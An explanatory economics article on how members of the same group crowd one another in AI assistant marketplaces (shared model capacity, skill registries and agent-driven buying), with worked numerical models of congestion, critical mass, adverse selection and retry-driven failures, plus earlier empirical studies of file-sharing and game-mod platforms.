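# Negative intra-group network externalities in AI assistant marketplaces

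## What does it mean for participants in an AI marketplace to crowd each other?

A network externality is the effect that one person's joining a service has on its value to other users. The familiar cases are positive, as when a new telephone subscriber gives existing subscribers one more person to call. The effect can also be negative, as when a new car on a busy road slows the cars already there. When people who join a group make a service worse for others in the same group, economists call this a negative intra-group network externality.

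AI assistants depend on shared resources: the computers that run the models, the public catalogues of add-ons, and the online markets where assistants have begun to search and buy on people's behalf. In each of these, members of the same group can hinder one another.

### Externalities, network externalities and groups

An externality is a cost or benefit to other people that the price does not include. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses pollution as the standard negative example. A factory owner counts fuel and wages but not the neighbours' medical bills, so he produces more than he would if he had to pay those bills too. Research is the usual positive example. A firm cannot charge everyone who builds on its discoveries, so it does too little research. An AI example is a company that has a language model write and send ten thousand sales emails. The company pays to have the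 emails written but not for the time recipients spend deleting them.

A network externality arises when one person's decision to join a network affects its other members. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished direct effects from indirect ones. Their example of a direct effect is the telephone, because its usefulness depends on how many other people subscribe. Their example of an indirect effect is the personal computer, because more owners of the same machine bring more software for it. AI assistants have both. People who send requests to the same model at the same hour compete for its chips, which is a direct and negative effect. People who adopt the same assistant give programmers more reason to write add-ons that every user can choose from, which is an indirect and positive effect. Katz and Shapiro considered only benefits. In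 their model, a network's value always rises with its size, though at a decreasing rate, so crowding cannot occur.

Later work on platforms sorts the effects by who causes them and who feels them, which Belleflamme and Peitz (2021), in *Platforms*, call the originator and the receiver. The effect is within-group, or intra-group, if both belong to the same group, and cross-group otherwise. More passengers on the car-sharing site BlaBlaCar make it more useful to drivers, which is a cross-group effect, and more users make a catalogue of AI add-ons more useful to developers. Drivers on a jammed road impose an intra-group effect on each other, as do two programmers whose nearly identical spreadsheet add-ons compete for the same position in search results.

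The phrase "negative intra-group externalities" comes from Belleflamme and Toulemonde's *Negative Intra-Group Externalities in Two-Sided Markets* (2009). They asked whether a new platform could use fees and subsidies to lure members away from an existing free one and still make a profit. They found that this might be impossible when the crowding effect is strong, but not too strong, relative to the benefit each group gets from the other, even though crowding on the existing platform might be expected to help the new one.

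The two ways of sorting these effects overlap but don't match exactly. An indirect effect among users consists of two cross-group effects in sequence, since users attract programmers and programmers serve users. A newcomer can therefore hurt their own group directly while helping it indirectly, through the other group. An extra seller takes customers from the other sellers, but may also widen the choice and lower prices enough to attract buyers who benefit all the sellers.

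It can also be hard to say where a group ends. Belleflamme and Peitz (2019), in *How to categorise network effects (and why)?*, describe a survey of online poker players in which more low-skilled players made a site more attractive and more high-skilled players made it less so. All the players might seem to belong to one group, since each additional player shortens the wait for a game, but a site that recruited them without regard to skill could fill up with experts and become worse for everybody. Something similar may hold for a shared AI model, where a person who asks a few questions a day and a company that runs automated jobs all night are both users but put very different loads on the machines.

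### A payoff formula

A single line holds most of what economists mean here:

u = v + a·(size of the other group) + b·(size of one's own group) − price

A member gets *u* from joining. The service would be worth *v* with nobody else on it, one more member of the other group adds *a*, and one more member of the member's own group adds *b*. A person joins if *u* exceeds the value of the alternative, which modellers usually set at zero. *Platforms and network effects* (Belleflamme and Peitz, 2016) gives the one-group version, without the *a* term. *Who benefits from increased competition among sellers on B2C platforms?* (Belleflamme and Toulemonde, 2016) adds within-group effects to a standard two-sided model.

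A negative b means that each member would, other things equal, prefer fewer of his own kind around.

Suppose 5,000 people use a catalogue of AI add-ons, programmers can list their work there free of charge, and v is zero. Each user is worth one cent a month to each programmer, and each programmer who lists reduces every listed programmer's earnings by 50 cents a month, his own included. With 60 programmers, each one gets $50 from the users, loses $30 to crowding, and keeps $20. A 61st would keep $19.50, so he joins. His arrival takes 50 cents from each of the other 60, or $30 in all, and leaves programmers as a group $10.50 worse off. The $30 is an externality because he had no reason to count it when deciding whether to join.

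The marketplace as a whole may still gain. If each of the 5,000 users values the extra choice at a third of a cent, their combined gain is nearly $17, more than the programmers lost. And if the newcomer brings 50 new users, his rivals earn as much as before. A negative b therefore does not show that a network has grown too large, let alone that it will shrink.

The straight-line form is a convenient simplification. *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (Peitz and Sato, 2025) notes that most theorists use it, but prefers a logarithmic form, in which the thousandth member adds less than the tenth. It also keeps the own-group effect at zero or above, which rules out crowding. With real crowding, each extra member tends to do more harm as the group grows, just as an extra car delays nobody on an empty road but delays many people a little at rush hour. The number b also combines benefits and harms into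 a net effect. For example, a guest who books through Airbnb leaves a review that helps later guests choose, but also takes a flat that one of them wanted.

### Lost service, lower prices and full markets

In the example, each programmer lost 50 cents. The formula doesn't show whether that money vanished or went to someone else, and the difference is important.

Congestion is a loss of service quality caused by high load relative to capacity. No one gains the time that drivers lose in a traffic jam, or that a user spends waiting because a model's chips are busy with other people's requests. Economists call effects like these real, or technological, externalities.

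The effect is different when rivals push down one another's prices. If twenty more programmers start selling add-ons that process invoices, and the going price falls from $10 to $6, each seller loses $4 a sale and each buyer gains $4. Economists call this effect, which works through prices, a pecuniary externality. Liebowitz and Margolis (1994) complained in *Network Externality* that writers on networks had failed to distinguish it from externalities that don't work through prices. They proposed using "network externality" only for cases of market failure and "network effect" for the rest.

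In Margolis's shoe example, each additional buyer slightly raises the price for all the others. This makes shoe buyers look like a network whose members harm each other, but their loss is a gain to shoemakers who could already produce cheaply. Making buyers account for their effect on one another would only reproduce what a single dominant buyer does. By the same reasoning, keeping new programmers out of a catalogue because they depress prices would protect the incumbents at the users' expense.

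A pecuniary effect, which works through prices, is not necessarily wasteful, but sometimes waste accompanies it. If the price of shoes rises because leather producers are getting in each other's way, the higher price reflects real congestion. And where people cannot insure against a fall in income or borrow to cover it, the gains and losses from a price change may not cancel out.

Belleflamme and Peitz count both congestion and competition between sellers as negative within-group effects, so the term does not distinguish between them. If programmers on a platform earn less as their number grows, that is evidence of a negative within-group effect (a negative b), but it does not yet show that anything has been wasted.

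Saturation is the third thing that people mistake for crowding. A service stops growing once nearly everyone who wants it has it, which need not make anyone worse off. Benefits can saturate too. Peitz and Sato quote an eBay example in which the first few listings transform a search for a vintage Rolex, but the searcher does not need 1,000 or 5,000 of them. In the formula, b is then close to zero, or a has faded. Sign-ups can slow in both saturated and congested networks, but removing some members would improve service for the rest of a congested network and hardly affect the rest of a saturated one.

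### Three settings

The first setting is access to a model, through a subscription or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. To serve a model, a company keeps it loaded on specialised chips in data centres, which process many users' requests together and return each answer piece by piece. The group is everyone who sends requests, whether by typing into a chat window or by running software built on the API. They share the chips' time. This setting does not require a second group. Some official definitions, such as the European Commission's in 2015, reserve the word "platform" for businesses with two or more sides, but Belleflamme and Peitz (2016) also include markets with a single group, provided an intermediary can manage the effects within it. A model provider can do this in several ways, including through price.

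Ownership affects how crowded a shared resource becomes. When a lake is open to everyone, too many people fish because none of them considers how much he reduces the others' catch. Margolis points out that a single owner would consider this, since worse fishing lowers what he can charge, and would limit entry to the efficient number. A model provider is in roughly the same position because it owns the capacity, sets the price, and loses customers when answers are slow. It has less control under a flat monthly fee, because subscribers pay nothing extra for another request, even at busy times.

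The second setting is the open registry, where the main goods are skills. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts at least six meanings of "skill" in the research literature. Here it means a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a task. An agent is an assistant that can act, for instance by running programs or opening files. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, part of the format's documentation, the agent reads only each available skill's name and description when it starts, loads the full instructions when a task matches, and opens any further files as it needs them. Reading the name and description takes about 100 tokens per skill, according to Anthropic's *Skills overview*. A token is a short piece of text, roughly a word or less. A plugin is a larger package that can bundle skills with commands and connections to outside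 services.

A registry is a public catalogue where makers list the skills, plugins or tools they publish and where users find them. Some registries list skills, and others list servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting an assistant to outside services. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* describes smaller catalogues that draw on a main registry and keep only some of its servers, such as those a company has approved.

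ClawHub, the skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, shows how easy it can be to list a skill. A copy of OpenClaw's *ClawHub* guide describes it as a free service where all skills are public. According to OpenClaw, anyone whose account on the code-hosting site GitHub is old enough can upload skills, and ClawHub runs automated checks on what they publish.

Makers form one group in a registry and users the other. Makers crowd each other by competing for the limited attention of users, who will look at a handful of search results, and of whoever checks the listings for faults and malice. The skills themselves are not scarce, because a skill is a text file that a million people can copy without leaving less for anyone else, a property that Helbling calls nonrival. With listing free, the price term in a maker's payoff is zero, so he pays nothing for the attention he takes up. Some of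 what he takes is a transfer, since a download that goes to his skill rather than another maker's is his gain and the other maker's loss. The time users spend sifting near-duplicates and the longer queue for review are net losses.

The catalogues are already large. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the site SkillsMP indexed over 4 million skill files, the collection SkillNet held more than 500,000 skills, and ClawHub listed over 85,000. The same skill can appear in more than one catalogue, so these figures cannot be added to get a total. Attention is concentrated on a small share of the listings. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top tenth of ClawHub's skills had received 46.93% of all downloads. A single assistant has only a small selection of skills installed at any time, called its installed library, and crowding within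 that library is separate from crowding in the registry.

In the third setting, AI agents search, negotiate and buy for people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect such agents to cut the cost of finding a seller and agreeing on terms, and list congestion among the frictions they bring. The buyers using these agents form one group and the sellers the other. Buyers share the sellers' stock and capacity to respond. If a plumber can answer twenty enquiries a day and two hundred agents each ask every plumber in town for a quote, most of the agents will wait, including those acting for people with a burst pipe. The marketplace operator has no control over the plumber's working day.

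Users of the same agent can also help each other. Agranat and Gal (2025) argue in *Fueling Concentration* that an agent that buys for many people pools their bargaining power. In their hypothetical example, an agent represents a quarter of the retailer Target's buyers, and Target might offer better terms rather than lose so many sales. This is a positive intra-group effect, with b above zero, and it is largely pecuniary because most of the buyers' gain comes out of Target's margin.

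## When does crowding make a network shrink?

People who expect crowding to make a popular service collapse usually argue that growth causes congestion, which makes the service worth less to each user, so users leave. In some popular accounts, this decline is exponential because positive network effects produce exponential growth and negative ones should do the reverse.

Each step from crowding to decline can fail, but the step from departures to decline is the weakest. Congestion eases when people leave, which gives those who remain a reason to stay. A network keeps shrinking only if each departure makes the next one more likely, and congestion alone makes it less likely. Crowding sometimes triggers one of several other mechanisms that can produce a lasting decline.

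### The argument in numbers

Suppose an AI assistant costs $4 a month, which just covers the cost of serving one subscriber. It has n million subscribers with identical tastes, and each of them values it, in dollars a month, at

value = 4 + 6n − 2n²

The 4 is what the assistant would be worth to someone using it alone. The 6n is the benefit of other subscribers, who might attract programmers to write add-ons. The 2n² is the loss from crowding, which grows faster than the number of subscribers. People join while the value exceeds the price and leave when it falls below. A subscriber's surplus is the value minus the price.

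| Subscribers (millions) | Value to each | Surplus to each at $4 | Total surplus at $4 (millions) | Surplus to each at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $0 | $0 | −$4.00 |
| 1 | $8.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0 |
| 1.5 | $8.50 | $4.50 | $6.75 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $8.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 | $0 |
| 2.5 | $6.50 | $2.50 | $6.25 | −$1.50 |
| 3 | $4.00 | $0 | $0 | −$4.00 |
| 3.5 | $0.50 | −$3.50 | −$12.25 | −$7.50 |

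Growth causes congestion only if capacity lags behind, and the formula assumes this lag. A provider that doubled its chips whenever its subscribers doubled might avoid most of the crowding.

A congested service can still become more valuable to each user as it grows. With 1 million subscribers, crowding costs each of them $2 a month, but each gets $6 of benefit from the others. Value per user keeps rising until the service has 1.5 million subscribers, then falls.

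A fall in value doesn't always make people leave. Between 1.5 million and 3 million subscribers, the value drops from $8.50 to $4. The assistant is still worth more than it costs, so people keep joining, and existing subscribers may complain that it has become slower but won't cancel.

Some of this growth is worthwhile. At 1.75 million, a newcomer gains about $4.38 a month and costs the other subscribers $1.75 between them. At 2 million, his gain and their loss are both $4, so total surplus is at its highest. At 2.5 million, he gains $2.50 and costs the others $10, but he joins anyway because he doesn't bear their loss. Entry stops at 3 million, where the surplus is zero and everyone is as well off as if the assistant had never existed. (If tastes differed, the keenest subscribers would still get something out of it.)

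The gap between the peaks at 1.5 million and 2 million resembles a result in *Congestible services and network effects* (Johari and Kumar, 2010). Johari and Kumar modelled identical users who share a resource and found that the service's manager may prefer a much larger subscriber base than any single user would. A talk on their joint work, *Positive Externalities, Negative Externalities, and Optimal Scale*, adds a result for users who also choose how heavily to use the service. At the size that is best for an individual user, users' self-interested choices match what a planner would choose for them, because the benefits and harms of a little extra use cancel out.

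Real services don't necessarily follow a curve with a single hump. Clay, Krishnan and Smith looked for both kinds of effect in six music-sharing networks from 2000 and 2001. But if the curve is roughly right, the assistant ends up with a million too many subscribers and stays that way.

### Why congestion stops itself

Suppose a promotion brings the assistant to 3.5 million subscribers. The value falls to 50 cents, below the $4 price, and people cancel. Each cancellation makes the assistant a little faster for everyone else, and once 3 million remain, nobody has a reason to leave. If another half a million left anyway, the value would rise to $6.50 and new subscribers would replace them.

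If people cancel at a rate proportional to what they are losing, the excess over 3 million subscribers decays exponentially, shrinking by roughly the same percentage each month. The total number of subscribers therefore approaches 3 million rather than zero.

Game theorists have a more general version of this result. In a congestion game, each player chooses among resources, such as roads or servers, and the delay on each depends on how many players choose it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has an equilibrium, an arrangement in which nobody can do better by switching alone.

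His proof defines a score for each way of distributing the drivers. Each road contributes the delay that one driver would suffer on it, plus the delay with two drivers, and so on up to the number actually there, and the score is the sum over all roads. When a driver switches roads, the score changes by exactly as much as his own delay, so every switch that reduces his delay also lowers the score. There are only finitely many ways to distribute the drivers, so such switches must eventually stop. Staying at home can be one of the options, with a fixed delay, so the result covers leaving as well as changing roads. If crowding is the only effect drivers have on each other, they can't all end up avoiding a road that a lone driver would want to use.

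A stable arrangement can still be inefficient. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one minute and a narrow road that takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so all the drivers take it and each spends a minute. If half took the wide road, the total would fall from 1,000 minutes to 750. Crowding has removed the narrow road's advantage, but the road stays full because no driver gains by switching alone. A toll could fix this. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that Pigou's example is the worst case when delays rise linearly with traffic, so selfish choices then never add more than a third to the lowest possible total delay. When delays rise more steeply, selfish choices can add much more.

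Crowding can also cause a one-time decline in a network if conditions change. Suppose subscribers start giving the assistant long overnight jobs, so that each uses more computing time and the crowding term rises from 2n² to 3n². At a price of $4, the plateau falls from 3 million subscribers to 2 million. A rival can have a similar effect. If it offers a surplus of $2.50 a month, people will leave the assistant until its surplus also reaches $2.50, at 2.5 million subscribers. Both declines stop on their own. A rival would have to offer more than $4.50 to draw away every subscriber, because the assistant can't match that at any size.

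### Falling below critical mass

If the price rises to $8, the assistant is worth buying only when it has between 1 million and 2 million subscribers. The network is stable at 2 million, because any additional subscriber would pay more than the assistant is worth, and anyone who left would be replaced. The critical mass is 1 million. A network smaller than that loses subscribers, while one between 1 million and 2 million grows.

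Suppose a long outage drives away 1.1 million of the 2 million subscribers. The assistant is now worth $7.78 to each of the remaining 900,000, which is 22 cents less than the $8 they pay. Some of them cancel, and this time their departure lowers the value for the rest. At 500,000 subscribers the value is $6.50, and it keeps falling until nobody is left. At a price of $4, the same outage would do no lasting damage, because people would have a reason to join at any size up to 3 million.

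Once this collapse is under way, the assistant isn't crowded, and another subscriber would improve it. Crowding may have caused the outage, but the network empties because each departure makes the assistant less useful to the subscribers who remain.

The higher price makes the network more fragile, but it also prevents overcrowding. It holds the network at 2 million, the size at which total surplus peaks, and the provider collects the $8 million a month that would otherwise have been lost to crowding.

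Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, described this kind of spiral in 1974 with a model that had no congestion. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, explains the main example. People differ in how much they care about reaching others, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each will pay up to their score multiplied by the share of the population that subscribes. At a price of 0.16, the critical mass is 20% of the population and the plateau is 80%.

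At any price above 0.25, there is no plateau. Suppose the price is 0.30 and everyone starts out as a subscriber. The 30% who value the service least leave, which makes it less useful to the other 70%, who had been willing to pay. If people reconsider in rounds, the share of subscribers then falls to 57%, 48%, 37%, 19% and zero. Rohlfs assumed that nobody is worse off when someone else joins, but he allowed for exceptions, such as a large number of life insurance salesmen signing up to solicit the other subscribers.

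Rohlfs also noticed that the outcome can depend on whether the people who want to join or the people who want to leave act first. Crowding can therefore start a collapse. Suppose a giveaway lifts the $8 assistant to 3.5 million subscribers. If they cancel gradually once they have to pay, the number settles at 2 million. But if 2.6 million of them cancel on the same day after a week of terrible service, the remaining 900,000 are below critical mass.

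### When the best members leave first

Departures do little to relieve congestion if the people who leave rarely used the service. Suppose 90 light users each send an assistant one request a day and 10 heavy users each send 100, for a total of 1,090. If slow answers drive away all the light users, the assistant loses 90% of its users but only 8% of its load, and it is almost as slow as before. If everyone pays the same monthly fee, the provider also has a financial problem, because the average subscriber now sends about nine times as many requests. Raising the fee to cover the cost would drive away the lightest remaining users.

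Insurers call this adverse selection. Akerlof (1970) used it in *The Market for "Lemons"* to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As the premium rises, the people who still want a policy are increasingly those who expect to need it, so the premium may never cover the cost of insuring them.

His main example was the used-car market, where sellers know more than buyers. Suppose that the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that an owner will sell only if he gets at least as many dollars as his car's quality. Buyers value a car at 1.5 times its quality but can't tell one from another, so they offer what the average car is worth to them. The average quality is 50, so they offer $75. Owners of cars better than 75 refuse to sell, which lowers the average to 37.5 and the offer to about $56. Now the owners of cars better than 56 withdraw, and the offer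 drops to $42. The seventeenth offer is 75 cents. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, but none of them changes hands. (Akerlof measured quality from 0 to 2, with the same multiplier.)

This is a negative effect within a group, since each poor car lowers the offers that all the other sellers receive. It differs from congestion because offers to the remaining sellers fall when a good seller leaves, whereas a driver who leaves a jammed road helps the remaining drivers. A market with a hundred cars unravels in the same way as one with a million, so growth contributes only if the newcomers are worse than the existing sellers or if it makes quality harder to judge.

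The unravelling is not inevitable either. If buyers valued the cars at twice their quality, the first offer would be $100 and every owner would accept. Keeping out the worst cars also helps. If all cars below quality 20 were excluded, the offer would still fall, but only to $60, and half of the remaining cars would sell. With a cutoff of 40, the first offer would be $105 and all the remaining cars would sell. Akerlof expected merchants who can recognise good cars to make a living by keeping out the bad ones.

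A free registry of AI skills has no prices, but users' patience could fall as prices do in Akerlof's used-car market. If users can't tell a carefully tested skill from a careless one, they will give both the same brief trial, and a maker who tests for a month may get no more downloads than one who tests for an afternoon. Good makers have no reason to remove their skills, since keeping them listed is free. They are more likely to stop updating them or writing new ones. The catalogue could therefore keep growing while its average quality declined. Download counts and reviews weaken this effect to the extent that they track quality, because Akerlof's argument requires that buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

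### When failed requests come back

A person who gives up on a slow service reduces its load. A program that gives up and tries again increases it.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A program that gets no answer within nine seconds resends its request, up to three times. For 200 seconds, new requests arrive at 20 a second, and the queue fills up. With about 100 requests ahead of it, a new request waits around ten seconds, so the answer comes after the program has stopped waiting. If every program uses all its retries, the normal 9.5 requests a second become 38. In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

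Without retries, the server would have cleared a backlog of 100 in about 200 seconds, because it can handle half a request a second more than it normally receives. Alvaro and colleagues point out that the standard mathematical model of a queue has no such stuck state. When they added retries, the queue could be either short or full at the same normal load. Reducing new requests to 8 a second let the server recover quickly.

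Engineers call this a metastable failure: a temporary shock leaves a system in a bad state that outlasts the shock. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, reproduced one with a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The server caught up after a mild surge, but after a more severe one its backlog grew without limit, partly because it was spending its time on retries of requests it had already answered.

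Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that turning customers away, the usual response, doesn't address the cause, because normal demand was always below capacity. The failure disappeared when programs waited longer after each failed attempt. The researchers expect that putting new requests ahead of retries would work even better, because it avoids the extra waiting.

These failures occur in real systems as well as in simulations. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Retries were the most common sustaining cause, present in more than half of the incidents. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. AI agents could make the problem worse if one failed call to a model causes an agent to restart a task that takes fifty calls.

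A collapse of this kind may make the assistant useless for an afternoon without reducing its subscriber count. But if the collapse lasts long enough for people to cancel, the network can fall below its critical mass.

### When the other group stops investing

When users leave, makers may follow, which can drive away more users. Suppose that one maker stops work for every 100 users who leave, and that each maker who stops causes another 50 users to leave. If slow service drives away 1,000 users, ten makers stop and 500 more users leave, then 250, and so on. The total loss approaches 2,000 users. But if each maker's departure drove away 120 users instead of 50, the successive losses would grow from 1,000 to 1,200 to 1,440. Departures also relieve congestion, and the faster service brings some users back. The network keeps shrinking only if the loss of makers matters more to users than the extra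 speed.

A network can also shrink because people expect it to. In Katz and Shapiro's model, people choose a product before they know how many others will choose it, and their expectations can be self-fulfilling. With the same costs and tastes, several firms may share the market, or one firm may have all the customers while the rest sell nothing because nobody expected them to sell anything. A programmer deciding whether to spend three months on an add-on has to make the same sort of guess. If enough programmers expect an assistant to lose users, it may get fewer add-ons and lose users as a result, even if it was never crowded. However, the model covers a single period, so it shows that both outcomes are possible but not how a market would move from one to the other.

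Schmalensee argues that expectations matter much less when people can leave easily or use several services at once. Most AI subscribers are in this position, so they can ignore the forecasts and cancel next month. Makers risk more because they do the work before they know how many users they will have. But a skill is a text file, and a maker who can list it in several registries risks less than someone who wrote software for a single brand of computer in 1985. This kind of decline is most plausible for add-ons that work with only one assistant.

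### Telling the cases apart

When answers are slow and membership is falling, subscribers may be moving to a better rival, or membership may be settling at a lower level. So these signs don't show that crowding is driving people away for good. Looking at who leaves and what happens to the service afterwards helps distinguish these cases.

| Case | Membership | Service for those who stay |
|---|---|---|
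| Overcrowded plateau | Roughly level, with newcomers replacing people who leave | Slow, but noticeably faster after departures |
| Below critical mass | Falling even though there is spare capacity | Fast, but with fewer people and add-ons to make it useful |
| Best members leave first | Light users cancel, or careful makers stop updating | Load per user rises, or average quality falls |
| Retry collapse | Little change at first | Attempts rise while successful answers fall, and the trouble outlasts the surge |
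| Other group stops investing | New add-ons and updates dwindle, sometimes before users leave | Normal speed, but a shrinking or ageing choice |

Adding capacity can help show why a network is shrinking. It should improve an overcrowded service almost at once, and more people will probably join. It does nothing for a service that has fallen below critical mass, or for a registry whose users can't tell good skills from bad ones. In a retry collapse, a little extra capacity may not be enough, because the server has to handle repeated requests as well as new ones.

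## What did crowding do on earlier digital platforms?

Economists studied crowding on trading sites, file-sharing networks and game platforms long before AI assistants had marketplaces. They found that crowding weakened the benefits of growth, and in one case roughly cancelled them. None of their studies followed a network that emptied because of crowding.

### A new platform against an old one

The 2009 model by Belleflamme and Toulemonde shows how moderate crowding among sellers can keep a new platform out. Two groups, which could be the makers and users of add-ons, trade on a platform that charges nothing. An intermediary opens a second platform and can either charge people to join or pay them to join. Each person uses only one platform, and members of the same group are identical. In *The Economics of Two-sided Markets*, Belleflamme (2012) explains that the intermediary makes an offer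 to one group, which decides before the other group gets its offer and decides.

Neither makers nor users will join a new platform without the other group. The platform's first offer therefore has to attract even people who expect everyone else to stay where they are.

Suppose there are 10 makers and 10 users. A maker earns $20 from each user on the same platform, and a user gets $19 of value from each maker. If makers don't compete, the old platform is worth $200 to each maker and $190 to each user. A user who moved alone would find nobody on the new platform, so the intermediary has to pay each user $190, or $1,900 in all. Once the users leave, the old platform is worthless to makers, and the intermediary can charge each of them the full $200. It collects $2,000 from the makers and keeps $100 after paying the users.

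Economists call this strategy divide and conquer. Without rivalry, it's profitable whenever one group as a whole has more at stake than the other. The intermediary pays the group with less at stake and charges the other.

Suppose each maker on a platform lowers every maker's earnings, including his own, by a fixed amount. The intermediary can pay either group first.

| Loss each maker causes every maker | Profit from paying users first | Profit from paying makers first |
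|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| $0.50 | $50 | −$65 |
| $1.20 | −$20 | −$16 |
| $1.80 | −$80 | $26 |

At $1.20, ten makers on the new platform would earn $188 each, or $1,880 in total, so their fees can't cover the $1,900 needed to pay users to move. Paying makers first also fails. Users will follow once half the makers have moved, and the fourth maker is the hardest to persuade. The new platform would still have too few makers to attract any users after his move, whereas he would earn $191.60 by staying on the old platform with only six rivals. The intermediary has to offer every maker that much, or $1,916 in total, and it can recover only $1,900 from the users.

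At $1.80, makers want to get away from each other so much that $187.40 is enough, and the new platform makes money again. It would still fail if makers and users had to decide at the same time.

Belleflamme (2020), in *An introduction to the economics of platform competition*, says competition among sellers both helps and hurts a new platform. Sellers will pay more to join if few others do, but a platform with few sellers has to spend more to attract buyers.

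The range in which entry fails can be narrow. In the example, it runs from $1.00 to about $1.43 and exists only because makers and users have almost the same amount at stake. If a maker earned $25 from each user instead of $20, paying users first would be profitable at every level of rivalry the model allows.

### Who gains when sellers crowd each other

In the 2009 model, the loss that makers cause each other is an assumption. Belleflamme and Toulemonde (2004) derived it from prices in *B2B marketplaces*. In their model, sellers supply an ingredient that each buyer turns into a different product. With 72 buyers and one seller, the seller earns 9 units of profit and the buyers earn 4.5 between them. When another seller enters, each seller earns 4 and the buyers earn 8 between them. The original seller loses more than half of its profit and sellers as a group lose 1 unit, but the buyers gain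 3.5.

An intermediary that has already attracted the buyers would therefore let in only one seller, because it can collect 9 in fees from one seller but only 8 in total from two. Its main expense is attracting the buyers, who prefer the old marketplace because more sellers compete for their business there, and who have to be compensated for leaving it. If the old marketplace has too many sellers, the new one isn't worth launching. If the launch succeeds, the buyers, sellers and intermediary end up with less total profit than before.

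The owner of a marketplace may prevent crowding among sellers for its own benefit, even though this reduces total profit. When platforms compete, buyers don't always gain from extra sellers. In their 2016 model with two platforms that charge fees, Belleflamme and Toulemonde found that more sellers can leave the sellers better off and the buyers worse off. Extra sellers directly hurt other sellers and help buyers, so the reversal has to come from changes in the fees.

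Peitz and Sato studied platforms with both within-group and cross-group effects, though they considered only helpful ones. In their model, people choose platforms based on quality and price, and network effects multiply any platform's advantage. On their scale, where 1 is the upper limit, a within-group effect of 0.4 alone multiplies an advantage by 1.67, and a cross-group effect of 0.5 alone multiplies it by 1.33. If both groups have both effects, the multiplier is 5.45, because every new member attracts people to their own group and to the other one, and those people attract more.

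With a within-group effect of −0.4, the same formula gives 0.82, so crowding would shrink a platform's lead, whereas helpful effects would magnify it. This fits Belleflamme's view that negative within-group effects help keep several platforms in business.

Peitz and Sato also found that a new platform always makes users better off overall if the only network effects are within groups. With cross-group effects, at least one group gains but the other may lose, partly because established platforms change whom they charge and whom they subsidise. If small platforms can enter freely, an improvement in an established platform's quality always helps one group and hurts the other.

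### Songs and queues

Network effects are hard to measure outside a model. Jullien, Pavan and Rysman (2021), in *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects*, name two main problems. People's choices influence each other at the same time, so it's unclear who is following whom. Something the researcher can't see, such as a well-designed product, may also attract everyone at once, which can make it look as if the platform's size attracted them.

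Music sharing was an early test of crowding. After Napster became popular in 1999, programmers copied its design and set up free networks called OpenNap. Songs stayed on members' computers, and central servers kept a catalogue of who had what. Anyone who downloaded a song automatically offered it to others, unless they turned sharing off. A new member could therefore increase both the supply of songs and the demand for them.

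*An Empirical Analysis of Network Externalities in Peer-to-Peer Music-Sharing Networks* (Asvanund, Clay and colleagues, 2002) followed the six most popular OpenNap networks from December 2000 to April 2001. Every 18 hours, a program that imitated an ordinary user logged in and searched for 170 songs by popular artists. The networks averaged about 3,100 users, and the largest reached 8,618.

Larger networks were more likely to have a given song and had more copies of it, but each additional user contributed less than the one before. The estimates also imply that 1,000 more users were associated with searches that took about 60% longer. In a separate sample of 582 downloads, the same increase was associated with about 50% more attempts before the program found a computer that would start sending the song immediately.

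Asvanund and colleagues concluded that such a network has a best size, beyond which another user harms the others more than he helps them. They gave no figure for that size, which would have required knowing how much users valued a song compared with a minute of waiting.

Their evidence that congestion grew is stronger than their evidence that its growth accelerated. In their equations for search time and download attempts, each additional user raises the total by a fixed percentage, so any increase will appear to accelerate. Their equation for download speed is a straight line, which can't show acceleration.

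The number of copies per user fell as networks grew. If everyone had kept sharing, copies would have increased in step with users, and downloads need not have become harder. One explanation is free riding, or taking songs without offering any, which economists expect to be worse in large groups. But the people in large networks may also have been different. During the study, Napster announced a subscription plan and then began filtering out copyrighted songs, which sent many of its users to OpenNap. Asvanund and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

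Free riding also limits what an operator can fix by adding capacity. An additional server was associated with searches about 8% shorter, but songs travelled directly between members, and a server couldn't make members share. According to Asvanund and colleagues, the operators also had little reason to expand because each additional user brought so little new music.

### Games that players built for nothing

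A free registry of AI skills has a closer precedent in computer games. In the early 2000s, several companies let players build new games, called mods, from the code of a commercial shooting game, as long as they didn't charge for them. *Unpaid Crowd Complementors* (Boudreau and Jeppesen, 2014) studied 3,049 mods for 85 such games between February 2002 and June 2004. It counted only mods that amounted to a new game, which took months of skilled work, and left out minor changes such as a new weapon or costume.

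Games with more mod makers also had more new mods each month, because some games were more attractive than others to both makers and players, not because having more makers led to more mods. When Boudreau and Jeppesen compared each game with itself over time, the relationship disappeared, so they call the apparent network effect a mirage.

To separate cause from effect, they looked for outside events that would change the number of players or the number of makers, but not both. For players, they used the spread of fast internet connections, which brought more people into online play but mattered little to makers, who did most of their work offline. For makers, they used the number of new computer science graduates in the United States.

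Boudreau and Jeppesen found that 10% more play led to about 2.7% more new mods a month. A 10% increase in the number of makers raised play by 0.9%, which produced about 0.24% more new mods. But it also directly reduced new mods by 0.6%, as makers responded to the extra competition. The net result was a fall of roughly a third of a percent, which they treat as no effect.

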